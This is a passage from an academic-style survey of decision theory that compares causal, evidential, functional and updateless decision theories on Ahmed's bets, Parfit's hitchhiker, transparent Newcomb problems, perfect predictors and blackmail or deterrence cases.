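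Schwarz adds a case that troubles EDT too. The agent has strong evidence both for some deterministic laws and for a past state that, together with those laws, implies that it lowers its arm. Lowering the arm signals that it accepts the conjunction of the two claims, and raising it signals rejection. On the supposition that the arm goes up, the conjunction must be false, so the signal is certainly true. On the supposition that it goes down, the signal is only probably true. Every suppositional theory therefore recommends rejecting a claim for which the agent has strong evidence. (Intuition may be less secure here than in Betting on the laws, since anyone who did raise an arm would be right.)

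Schwarz could get the verdict he wants by including an impossible cell. Leonard Savage's formulation of decision theory assigns an outcome to every pair of act and state, even an impossible one. If the state is that the conjunction is true, the outcome of raising the arm is "signals falsely", and since this state is very probable, the agent should lower its arm. Deleting every impossible cell would rule out this argument as well as Ahmed's bad one. Schwarz is uneasy about the solution because the outcome seems either incomplete or contradictory, and he doesn't know how an agent should value a contradiction.

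Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* questions the assumption in Elga's proof that the agent evaluates both cases with the same credences. Fusco argues that deliberation can change them. Suppose a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected it to travel there. An agent that is 75% confident of staying values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75. As it travels towards Secaucus, it becomes confident that the money is there. Similarly, an agent betting on the laws can become confident that it will raise its hand, and so confident in H, while in Newcomb on the past it becomes confident that H is false. No single set of credences supports both choices, but the agent can finish deliberating with different credences in the two cases.

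The change in credences probably does not solve the problem. Fusco requires that supposing an act leave the probabilities of causally independent states unchanged. If this requirement applies to both H and D, Elga's related result rules it out whenever the agent's credence in D is above 1/2, however deliberation has changed that credence. If it applies only to the proposition that the payoffs depend on, which is D in one case and H in the other, both verdicts follow without any change in credence. The reply also does not help with Ahmed's bet, where under CDT Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every credence in P.

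### Whether the agent has a decision to make

Sobel's argument about infallible predictors proves too much, because it would also imply that an agent that believes in determinism can never think two acts are open to it, and so never faces a decision. In a review of Ahmed's book that Sandgren and Williamson discuss, James Joyce makes the narrower suggestion that an agent is working out what it will do, rather than choosing, if it frames its problem in terms of possibilities that already settle what it will do. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can divide the possibilities into rain and no rain, and neither of these settles what they will do. In Ahmed's bet, the payoffs depend on P, which does settle what the agent will do.

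Sandgren and Williamson ask why an agent's interest in a fact about the past should decide whether it has a choice. They also describe a bet on one of two acts. The first act pays $100 and could result from only one past state. The second could result from either of two past states, Q or R, and it loses $100 given Q and wins $200 given R. Barbara is practically certain of Q and Ian is practically certain of R. It seems that Barbara should take the first act and Ian the second, but decision theory can't be used to advise them if neither has a decision to make. Barbara's position is strange, because Q implies that she takes the second act, so she is almost certain that she will not follow the advice. Still, the advice seems better than its opposite.

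Schwarz currently prefers to say that there is no fact about what the agent should do, either in the bet on the past or in the bet on the laws. His reason, which differs from Joyce's, is that the supposition CDT needs may be undefined for the propositions involved, in which case the theory has no values to compare. This stops CDT from giving bad advice, but it conflicts with Schwarz's own judgment that someone with strong evidence for a law should obviously affirm it.

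Ahmed also answers the objection that determined agents do not really choose. In his example, the laws involve chance and Q is now a claim about the remote past. Given the laws, the agent should be 80% confident that Q is true if and only if it takes the second of two bets. The first bet wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not. The second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. The first is $2 better whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends it. But if the agent takes the first bet, it should be only 20% confident of winning, so the bet is worth 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20. The second is worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20. Either bet could be taken whether Q is true or false, and nothing forces the agent to take one over the other. A causal theorist can accept CDT's advice as a case of two-boxing against a fallible predictor, but cannot dismiss the example by denying that the agent has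 a choice.

### Letting the past or the laws depend on the act

Cian Dorr rejects Lewis's miracles. On his account, if the agent had acted differently, the laws would have been the same, and the past would have differed in microscopic detail all the way back. If CDT uses this account, P is false on the supposition that the agent takes Bet 1, so Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. The probability of D also stays the same whichever act the agent considers, so the agent endorses the laws it believes in. Of Elga's verdicts, this approach has to reject the second.

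The difficulty returns when an agent bets on the past. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, imagine a scientist who is sure of determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain exact state. She must either endorse or deny in print that it was in that state. On Dorr's account, the past would have been different if she had made the other choice, so CDT permits her to deny what she firmly believes. Kment has a similar counterexample with Ahmed's payoffs. In Kment's case, the proposition is that the laws, together with the state that the actual world was in yesterday, necessitate that the agent takes Bet 2. Since Dorr's account keeps the laws the same whichever act the agent considers, Bet 1 is again better in each column and certain to lose.

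Schwarz has a different worry, which is that even if the desirable past would have occurred had the agent acted in a certain way, the act would not have caused it. If the act is slightly unpleasant and brings about nothing good, it is hard to see why a causal theorist would recommend it. Brian Hedden accepts that what would happen if an agent performed an act can differ from what the act would cause. He gives up CDT and ranks acts by what would happen if the agent performed them. Ahmed's objection that such a theory does not deserve to be called causal then no longer matters, but Hedden's approach still leaves a choice between varying the past and varying the laws. Varying the laws again implies that the agent should deny D.

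Williamson and Sandgren allow counterfactuals to describe impossible worlds, so that if the agent had acted differently, the past and the laws would both have been just as they are, even though together they rule out the act. If D is true, an agent that denied it would then have been wrong, and CDT recommends endorsing D. But P also keeps its truth value whichever bet the agent takes, which restores the argument for Bet 1. Williamson and Sandgren accept this and rely on a separate rule to exclude the $10. Dmitri Gallow also responds to Ahmed by proposing a new semantics for counterfactuals.

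McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, doubts that the same facts should stay fixed in every problem. Ordinary counterfactuals depend on context. It can be true in one conversation that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons in the Korean War, and true in another that he would have used catapults. McNamara proposes that each decision raises a question, such as how much money is in the closed box or whether D is a law, and that the agent should hold the answer fixed. The answer must be causally independent of the act. On this proposal, the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and endorses D in Betting on the laws. Elga's proof does not apply, because the method of supposing changes from one problem to the next.

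Ahmed's bet is harder for this approach because the agent could hold fixed either whether P is true or whether the laws hold. If it holds fixed whether P is true, Bet 1 is better whether P is true or false. If it holds fixed whether the laws hold, then as long as they do, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. McNamara thinks Bet 2 is clearly right, and he extends the approach to cases in which the context leaves open what stays fixed. Elga considers a theory of this kind worth exploring, but warns that it is not obvious how to specify in general which facts to hold fixed, especially in problems that combine features of his two cases.

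### Leaving out the impossible cells

Sandgren and Williamson argue that an agent should ignore outcomes it knows to be impossible, and they reject Ahmed's claim that a causal theorist is not entitled to do this. In their view, the agent can first remove any act-state pair that would violate the laws, and then compare the causal consequences of the pairs that remain. For each act, it conditions its credences on the states compatible with that act. In Ahmed's bet, this leaves only "P is false" for Bet 1 and only "P is true" for Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

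The rule can make a large difference. In another of their examples, Simone can bet on a claim about the past that she believes with credence 0.99. She wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that the claim, if true, determines that she does not bet, so she cannot win by betting. At her present credence, CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. With the impossible win removed, the bet is worth −$10, and she should refuse it.

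The agent removes a cell only if it knows that this particular combination of act and state violates the laws of nature. A general belief in determinism is not enough, so the theory still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether an agent should also remove outcomes that an oracle or a god has ruled out. Their theory therefore does not settle the case of the perfect predictor unless the predictor's accuracy follows from the laws of nature.

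Seidenfeld's objection applies here too. Suppose the agent is only 99% confident that P, if true, determines Bet 2, and that P, if false, determines Bet 1. If it may remove only cells that are certainly impossible, it must restore both cells and take Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a small change in credence can mark the difference between an impossible outcome and a possible one. They also consider letting the agent remove cells that it thinks very likely violate the laws, or cells that it knows violate them, but they do not choose among the three rules. They leave for later work cases like Ahmed's bet with chancy laws, in which no cell is impossible.

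Kment's theory makes the change less abrupt. He proposes that the agent evaluate each act assuming that the act is compatible with every fact its decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. The resulting values match EDT's if the agent is sure that those facts determine its act, match CDT's if it is sure that they do not, and are a weighted average of the two if it is unsure. In Ahmed's bet, the theory recommends Bet 2.

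Kment's theory also has consequences that many causal theorists would resist. It implies that an agent certain of determinism should one-box in Newcomb's problem, even against a predictor that is right only 99% of the time. Another surprising result comes from Kment's own example of a bet on the laws, where the agent should deny L even though its credence in L is 70%. The agent gives 60% to the possibility that law L holds and determines that it will deny L, 10% to the possibility that L holds and determines that it will assert L, and 30% to the possibility that L is false and nothing determines its act. Assuming that asserting L is compatible with the unaffected facts rules out the 60% possibility, so the probability of L becomes 10/40, or 1/4. Assuming that denying L is compatible with those facts rules out the 10% possibility, so the probability that L is false becomes 30/90, or 1/3. The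 theory therefore favors denying L, which Kment finds plausible on reflection.

Both theories also bring back the ratio formula. To evaluate Bet 1, Sandgren and Williamson condition on P being false, and Kment conditions on Bet 1 being compatible with the past and the laws. An agent that is certain of determinism and certain that it will take Bet 2 gives both conditions zero credence, so the formula yields 0/0. A Popper function can supply the missing value in Ahmed's bet, because losing $1 is the only outcome left for Bet 1, but it does not always help. If Barbara or Ian were certain of taking the act that pays $100, the other act would have two possible causes, each with zero credence, and the unconditional credences would not determine whether to expect a loss of $100 or a gain of $200.

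## Parfit's hitchhiker and the visibly full box

In Ahmed's bets, the agent cannot see which past state obtained. If it could, and if it were certain how that state determined its act, it would know which bet it was about to take. In two well-known problems, the agent can look before it chooses, so it may have to rule out something it might see.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a traveller stranded in the desert and a driver who could take him to town. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the driver wants $1,000 on arrival, dying in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the traveller is in town, CDT recommends refusing to pay, because he is already safe and gains nothing by paying. EDT also recommends refusing, because he already knows he is in town, so paying would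 be evidence only that he is $1,000 poorer. A traveller who knows that he follows either theory cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves him behind.

The other is Newcomb's problem with nothing hidden. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, described an early variant, which Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes. The subject first takes whatever is in the opaque box and learns what it is, and then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. A later version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, makes both boxes transparent and also makes the predictor's rule more specific. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. (Greene warns that Parfit and some others use "transparent" for an agent whose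 choices other people can predict, not for the boxes.)

An agent that sees two full boxes can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. CDT recommends two-boxing, as it does when box B is closed. EDT recommends one-boxing when box B is closed, because one-boxing is evidence that it contains the million. When the agent can already see the million, two-boxing is only evidence that the predictor made a mistake, so EDT recommends two-boxing too. The predictor can foresee this, so followers of both theories usually find box B empty.

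FDT and UDT recommend paying the driver and taking one box. An FDT agent that sees a full box considers what would happen if its decision procedure returned "both boxes" on that input. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. A UDT agent reaches the same choice by comparing whole plans.

### What the plans are worth

Suppose the driver is wrong 1% of the time about either kind of traveller. The plans are then worth

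Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

For the boxes, suppose that the agent takes both whenever it finds box B empty. Its plans for a full box are worth

One-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two-box: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

The better plan wins by $979,010 in both problems. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and adding $1,001,000 to each outcome in the desert does give the matching outcome with the boxes. With a perfect predictor, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, while one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the gap grows to $999,000. Paying and one-boxing remain the better plans as long as the predictor is right just over half the time.

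Few people dispute these sums, but there is disagreement about whether the value of a plan should guide an agent that can already see the money. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents would commit to one-boxing if given advance notice of the problem, and that it is rational to act as one would have committed to act. (A CDT agent would need the notice before the predictor made her forecast, since a later commitment could not affect what is in the box.) *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a forum post from the effective altruism community, turns the commitment into a deposit. Before seeing the boxes, the agent can put $1,001 in escrow, refundable only if it one-boxes. An agent that has made the deposit and then sees a full box does $1 better by one-boxing. However, the post has trouble showing that an EDT agent would choose to make the deposit.

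Greene traces the dispute to two experiments. If an experimenter varied the act and held the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxers would always leave with $1,000 more. If she varied people's decision theory and let the predictor respond, those whose theory recommends one-boxing would be much richer. Defenders of two-boxing think that only the first experiment bears on what is rational, and one of them, Frank Arntzenius, calls people who one-box here "insane". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many two-boxers would pay the driver. They suspect that people's intuitions depend on the framing, such as the sight of the money in one story and the ingratitude of cheating a rescuer in the other.

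None of this depends on zero credence. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a committed two-boxer has a 1% chance of seeing a full box, and it is clear what it would do then. If the predictor is 100% accurate, the two-boxer has no chance of seeing a full box, and the question of what it would do if it saw one is much harder to understand.

### What a perfect driver predicts

Suppose the driver is never wrong and the traveller's rule is to refuse whatever happens. To decide whether to stop for him, she needs to know what he would do in town. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris_Leong explains why there may be no answer. The steps are as follows:

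1. If the traveller is in town, the driver took him there.
2. She takes only people who she predicts will pay.
3. She is never wrong, so he pays.
4. By his own rule, he refuses.

The supposition that he is in town therefore implies that he both pays and refuses. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). From "he pays" it follows that either he pays or the moon is made of cheese. Since he does not pay, the moon is made of cheese. The same two steps would prove any other statement. "If he were in town, he would pay" and "if he were in town, he would refuse" are therefore both provable, so the driver seems to have nothing definite to predict.

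For a traveller who always pays, the first three steps apply but the fourth does not, so there is no contradiction. The scene in town is therefore conditionally consistent.

A perfect driver has to be right about what each hitchhiker would do in town, including those she leaves in the desert. Otherwise, a driver who left everyone there would count as perfect even if all of them would have paid, because nobody would ever prove her wrong. It is unclear that there is a fact about what the refuser would do in town, and the driver does not avoid this problem by leaving him in the desert on the grounds that he would prove her wrong if she took him.

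Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* has a similar gap in the evidence in its version of the story. Everyone who has seen a full box has one-boxed. Some people who found the box empty indignantly insisted that they would have one-boxed if it had been full. Nobody can test their claim directly, and the entry says only that they are probably wrong, given the predictor's accuracy in the cases people can test.

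Chris_Leong considers having the driver predict whether the traveller could coherently be in town. If he could, she can count on being paid. She then rescues only travellers who would pay, but this doesn't explain why a refuser's presence in town is incoherent. His rule of refusing to pay there would have to be a commitment about how to act in an impossible situation. If everything is true in every impossible situation, then all of them seem to be the same, and refusing to pay in a town he cannot reach would be no different from refusing to pay on a square circle.

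### A driver who errs once in 10,000

The obvious fix is to let the driver make mistakes. In Chris_Leong's example, someone draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If the number is 1, the driver picks the traveller up whether or not he would pay, and otherwise she predicts perfectly. Suppose the number is 120 and a traveller who would refuse to pay is still in the desert. We can easily imagine, without contradiction, that if the number had been 1, he would be in town, refusing to pay.

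The values barely change. A payer always gets a lift, so paying is worth −$1,000. A refuser gets one only when the number is 1, so refusing is worth 0.9999 × (−$1,000,000) = −$999,900. This error is also harmless, because the number has nothing to do with the traveller's character or anything else he cares about. In the cosmic-ray example, by contrast, the error itself sent the agent to hospital.

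Chris_Leong objects that an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one that is only very accurate. For example, a traveller might pay fallible drivers but refuse to pay infallible ones. If a perfect driver predicts his choice by imagining that she errs once in 10,000 predictions, she wrongly concludes that he would pay and takes him to town. If he instead pays only infallible drivers, she leaves behind someone who would have paid her. Imagining an error rate of one in a billion does not help, because his rule depends on whether she can err at all.

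EDT can produce a traveller of the second kind. If he is in town and knows that the driver is perfect, his credence in refusing is zero. On Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of EDT, paying is then his only option, so he pays. If the driver might have erred, the traveller can give refusing some credence, and he refuses because it is worth $1,000 more than paying. On this definition, a perfect driver can rescue an EDT traveller, while a driver who errs once in 10,000 almost always leaves him to die. Under CDT, refusing is worth $1,000 more than paying with either driver, even though the traveller knows that nobody refuses a perfect one.

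Arbital's entry makes the predictor fallible from the start. She has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. If she were perfect, an agent that saw a full box and considered two-boxing would have to condition on something it could see was impossible, which the entry treats as a new and distracting problem. A fallible predictor suits the entry's purpose, which is to show that EDT agents, who get rich in the ordinary Newcomb problem, can also end up poor. With a perfect predictor, EDT's comparison would be undefined, or EDT would recommend one-boxing because there was no other act left to compare.

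A trick in the same entry shows how much a visible box can tell an agent about its own future choice. Suppose the agent has until the evening to choose. It resolves that if box B is full, it will one-box if and only if the stock market ends the day higher. If it then sees a full box, it buys options that pay out when the market rises. The full box is strong evidence that the agent will one-box, and therefore that the market will rise. With a perfect predictor, the evidence would be conclusive.

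### Inputs instead of situations

Chris_Leong's own solution keeps the driver a perfect predictor but has her predict what the traveller would output if he received an input representing being in town, rather than what he does in town. A chess program can return a move for a position that no legal game could reach. Similarly, the refuser can return "refuse" for an input that represents being in town, even though he will never get there.

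The formal model has four parts. The first is a set of partial descriptions of the world, which leave out how the traveller makes decisions. The hitchhiker problem has three: the traveller is in the desert at the start, he ends up in town, or he ends up still in the desert. The second part is a set of observation sequences, one for each description. These include the rules of the problem, as though an oracle had told them to the traveller. The third is a fixed procedure f, which turns each sequence into the number (1, 2 or 3) that labels the matching description. The fourth is the traveller's decision procedure d, which takes a number and returns an act.

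A world in which the refuser is in town is contradictory, but d avoids the contradiction because its input is the label 2, not the world itself. For a traveller who always pays, d(2) is "pay", and for one who never pays, d(2) is "refuse". We can therefore define a perfect driver as one whose prediction always equals d(2). She leaves the refuser in the desert, without anyone having to suppose that he is in town.

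If the traveller is human, we can imagine that the driver builds a film set so convincing that he takes it for the town. A traveller who refuses to pay can be on the set without contradiction, and the driver can learn from what he does at the cash machine there whether he would pay in the real town. The set works as a test only if he cannot distinguish it from the town, so his input is the same in both places and he cannot cheat by paying on the set and refusing in the town.

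A refuser who received the "town" input could conclude that, as he understands the problem, he should not be receiving it. Chris_Leong answers that the refuser's understanding might be wrong. The refuser's rule is therefore a commitment to respond in a certain way to a certain sequence of observations, and it has content even if he never observes that sequence.

Chris_Leong concludes that we can meaningfully ask what an agent does given an impossible input, but not what it does in an impossible situation. Calling the second question meaningless may be too strong, since an input that represents a situation gives us one way to reason about it. But the distinction removes the worst effect of the principle of explosion. Even if two impossible situations are logically equivalent, the inputs that represent them can differ, so the refuser can respond one way to an input representing the town and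 another way to one representing a square circle.

The solution requires the problem to specify which input counts. Suppose a traveller pays if he arrives by day and refuses if he arrives by night. Both arrivals fit the description "in town", so that description doesn't determine whether he pays. Chris_Leong proposes describing the world in more detail, including what the agent sees, even where the details would not normally matter to the decision. The driver's question then has a definite answer, but only because the problem's author has specified when she would drop him off.

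The method also does not explain how to suppose that a false mathematical statement is true. One could give an agent the input "the 1000th digit of pi is even" and record its response, but Chris_Leong accepts that this does little to show what would follow if the digit were even.

### How updateless plans cover the full box

After rereading a description of UDT, Chris_Leong added a note saying that the theory already uses something very similar. Chris_Leong sees the post's main contribution as making this explicit. UDT's plans include entries even for observations the agent could not make without contradiction, and the predictors in UDT problems respond to those entries rather than to what the agent does in those situations.

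As with Alice's plan to retaliate, a plan's entry for something the agent will never see can determine what the plan is worth. If an agent facing a perfect predictor changes its entry for a full box from "both boxes" to "one box", the probability of seeing a full box goes from 0 to 1 and the plan's value rises from $1,000 to $1,000,000. To compare the two plans, the agent needs to know only what each one instructs and how the predictor responds, so it never has to estimate what it would be like for a two-boxer to face a full box.

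Chris_Leong's procedure f assigns each input a single description of the world, and that description must be consistent for at least some agents. UDT's function instead assigns probabilities to entire histories, so UDT can also handle uncertainty about the predictor.

### A forecast that no predictor can make

Drescher's predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box. A seemingly simpler rule is to predict what the agent will actually do, and to fill the box if and only if the prediction is that the agent will take one box. As Arbital's entry points out, no predictor can follow this rule for every possible agent. Gibbard and Harper's variant seems to use this rule, since the variant changes only the time at which the subject learns what is in the box.

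An agent can defeat the predictor by taking both boxes if box B is full and only box B if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, she fills box B, and the agent takes both boxes. If she forecasts two-boxing, she leaves box B empty, and the agent takes only that box. Her forecast is wrong in both cases, and a cleverer predictor would do no better, because the agent can tell her forecast from box B and does the opposite.

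An agent has four possible plans. The table gives what each one earns from a perfect predictor under the two rules.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Predictor asks about the full box | Predictor forecasts the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
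| both boxes | one box | $0 | no correct forecast |

Drescher's predictor can predict the contrary agent in the last row correctly. She predicts only what it would do on seeing a full box. It would take both boxes, so she leaves box B empty. The agent then takes only box B and gets nothing, which doesn't contradict her prediction because the box was empty.

Chris_Leong's inputs do not fix the unconditional rule. The hitchhiker case needed them because it was unclear what the refuser would do in town, although there was a consistent history in which he stayed in the desert. With the contrary agent, both responses are clear from the beginning, but no history satisfies the predictor's rule, so the fault is in the rule and the only remedy is to choose a different one.

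*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers predictors that simulate the agent's response to each state of the box once, or many times in case the agent randomizes. Another predictor simulates the response to one state, and simulates the response to the other only if the agent's choice is inconsistent with seeing the first. These predictors create different decision problems, even though an agent looking at two full boxes would see the same thing in each.

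### What to plan for the empty box

A one-boxer facing a perfect predictor of Drescher's kind never sees an empty box, and the predictor does not forecast what the agent would do on seeing one. The instruction for an empty box therefore makes no difference, so the first two plans in the table earn the same amount. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the one-boxer finds the box empty 1% of the time, and taking the $1,000 in that case adds 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 to the value of the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that an agent that sees an empty box should take both. The instruction matters more for an agent that would two-box on seeing a full box. That agent finds box B empty 99% of the time, so taking the $1,000 in that case adds $990 to the value of its plan.

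If the predictor forecasts the actual choice, the advice reverses. Suppose an agent plans to take one box if B is full and both if it is empty. Forecasts of one-boxing and two-boxing would each come true, so the rule does not determine which one the predictor makes. If she tosses a coin, the plan is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500. *Counterfactual Strategies*, a short forum post, describes the solution, which is to commit to taking only B, even if it is visibly empty. A forecast of two-boxing would then be false, so a perfect predictor has to fill the box, and the plan is worth $1,000,000.

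The agent never has to leave the $1,000 beside an empty box, because the instruction to do so guarantees a full box. Soares extends this reasoning to decisions in general. An agent that left the instruction at "both boxes" could lose $999,000. Adding a small tremble, or chance of error, would not by itself reveal the right instruction. At 99% accuracy, Drescher's predictor gives the agent a reason to take the $1,000 from beside an empty box, while a predictor that forecasts the actual choice gives it a much stronger reason to leave the money there.

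### An ill-formed problem, a gap or ordinary planning

An agent that sees a million dollars left by a perfect predictor can deduce that it will one-box. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, concludes that, strictly speaking, it makes no sense to ask what this agent should do, because only one choice is consistent with what it knows. To recover a real decision, we have to erase some of its information. If we erase what it will choose, we must also erase the sight of the million, since that gives the choice away. Two consistent cases are then left: agents that one-box, who see the million and receive it, and agents that two-box, who see an empty box and receive $1,000. One-boxing is better. (Even here, we need the earlier idea of an impossible input to define what the predictor foresees about the two-boxers.)

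Erasing the right amount takes care. In one of Chris_Leong's examples, after choosing boxes, one-boxers choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, some two-boxers end up with $1,000 and others with $10,001,000, so two-boxing has no single value. The solution is to evaluate one plan that covers all three decisions. The best such plan is to two-box and then take the $10 million. Chris_Leong holds that there is no decision problem when no erasure leaves a consistent set of alternatives.

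Others dismiss these cases because they think perfect predictors cannot exist. The Alignment Forum entry suggests replacing the agent with a computer program whose source code and future input the predictor can read. A hardware fault or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong, but the perfect predictor is then a reasonable idealization of something people could build. Removing perfect predictors also would not settle the main disagreement. If the predictor is 99% accurate, every situation in the story is possible and every conditional probability can be well defined, but CDT and EDT still recommend the choices that get travellers left in the desert.

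That counts against blaming their losses on zero credence. Both theories evaluate acts given what the agent has seen, which already rules out the possibility that the driver leaves him behind. Critics regard this as a gap in the theories. Defenders reply that the traveller in town really is $1,000 better off if he refuses, and that the driver rewards people for being disposed to act irrationally. EDT has the additional problem of division by zero, but only when the predictor is perfect, and fixing it does not help the traveller. If EDT is defined to leave out impossible acts, he pays because there is no other act to compare with paying. If a tremble restores the comparison, he refuses.

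UDT plans for observations that its chosen plan rules out just as it plans for any others, as long as the problem specifies which inputs the predictor consults and her rule can be satisfied for every plan. The hitchhiker problem and Drescher's boxes can meet both conditions. But following the plan can leave the agent worse off once it reaches the situation it planned for. The traveller hands over $1,000 that he could safely keep, and in the Bomb case, following the same kind of plan kills the agent.

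## Plans for threats that the plan itself prevents

A traveller who plans to pay the driver has to pay on nearly every trip, but the best plan for dealing with blackmail can be one that the agent seldom or never carries out. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who holds information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

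Once the program is running, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she threatens people who follow either theory. FDT recommends refusing, so she leaves FDT agents alone. As with Alice's plan to retaliate, the instruction to refuse protects the agent even though the agent never has to follow it.

If the blackmailer can make mistakes, an agent that plans to refuse will sometimes be threatened and have to carry out the plan. Suppose that she always threatens people who would pay, and that she threatens a refuser by mistake with probability e. Paying then costs $1,000 every time and refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is the better plan if e is below 0.1%, and paying is better if e is above that. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, e is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average. An FDT agent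 that receives the threat therefore refuses, although it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost it $1,000,000.

The break-even error rate is the demand divided by the threatened loss, so a larger demand makes refusing attractive even against a poor predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who threatens a stock-trading AI system with a virus that will cost it $150 million unless it pays $100 million. With those figures, refusing would be the better plan even if the researcher threatened six in ten refusers by mistake.

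### Deterrence by ordinary causes

Nuclear deterrence is an older example of a plan that prevents its own use. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, because it fears that its rival would discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that the nation is right to form the intention, though it would be wrong to carry it out. He calls such intentions "self-stultifying" because, when they succeed, they prevent the circumstances in which the agent would act on them.

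Here the plan prevents the attack by ordinary causes, because the rival learns of the intention and holds back. Kavka requires only that the intention very probably deter the attack, so the attack keeps some positive probability. Even if the rival were certain to hold back, one could describe an attack followed by retaliation without contradiction, since nothing in the example makes the rival infallible. By contrast, a story in which a perfect blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse contradicts the description of her.

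Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot adopt the plan at all, because rationally intending an act requires reasons for the act itself, and this agent has reasons only for having the intention. Instead, the agent could hand the decision to a machine that retaliates automatically or to people known to be vengeful. Failing that, it would have to corrupt itself, for example through a re-education program that changed its values. This difficulty does not arise under UDT's assumption that the agent can follow whichever plan it has chosen.

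Philosophers also disagree about whether a good plan makes it rational to carry the plan out. On the philosopher David Gauthier's early view, as MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, explains it, an intention that best serves the agent's aims is rational, and this makes the intended act rational too, even if the act does not serve those aims. David Lewis rejects this step in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, he argues, so the first can be right and the second wrong. (Lewis also considers the paradoxical case "completely bogus" as a picture of the deterrence his country actually practised.)

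FDT's advice to refuse a mistaken blackmailer is close to Gauthier's early view. According to MacIntosh (2013), Gauthier's 1994 theory no longer covers threats, only assurances such as a promise to cooperate. One reason to separate them is that a traveller who keeps his promise to pay is still better off than if he had been unable to make it, because the promise saved his life. But a nation that retaliates after deterrence has failed is worse off than if it had never planned to retaliate. Someone who loses $1,000,000 by refusing a mistaken blackmailer is also worse off for having planned to refuse.

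A CDT agent can see the value of a deterrent plan when adopting it will cause the deterrence, so it would bind itself to refuse if it could do so before the blackmailer made her prediction. Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" removes this opportunity. The researcher already has a copy of the agent's original source code, and the agent then gets a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. Modifying itself now cannot causally affect what the researcher infers from the old code, so a CDT agent sees no benefit in it. The researcher works this out, deploys the virus and collects $100 million. An agent that expected the researcher's model of the old code to reach the same decision it does would make the modification, and the researcher would leave it alone, even though the modification causes nothing that the researcher observes.

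### XOR blackmail

Levinstein and Soares's version of XOR blackmail, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, uses larger sums than the earlier example. Termites would cost the owner $1,000,000, and the letter demands $1,000. As before, the honest predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The letter explains this rule.

Suppose that her predictions are perfect. There are four combinations of letter and termites, and the owner's plan determines which two are consistent with her rule:

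| | Owner would pay | Owner would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | contradictory | loses $1,000,000 |
| Letter, no termites | loses $1,000 | contradictory |
| No letter, termites | loses $1,000,000 | contradictory |
| No letter, no termites | contradictory | loses nothing |

If the chance of termites is 1%, the expected losses are

Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000.

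Refusing saves $990 on average, all of it from houses without termites. (Levinstein and Soares's formula also includes the $1,000 payment when there are termites, although no letter would then arrive, so it gives a saving of $1,000.) In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a trading system faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the demand is for $100 million. A payer then expects to lose $100.2 million, and a refuser $0.6 million.

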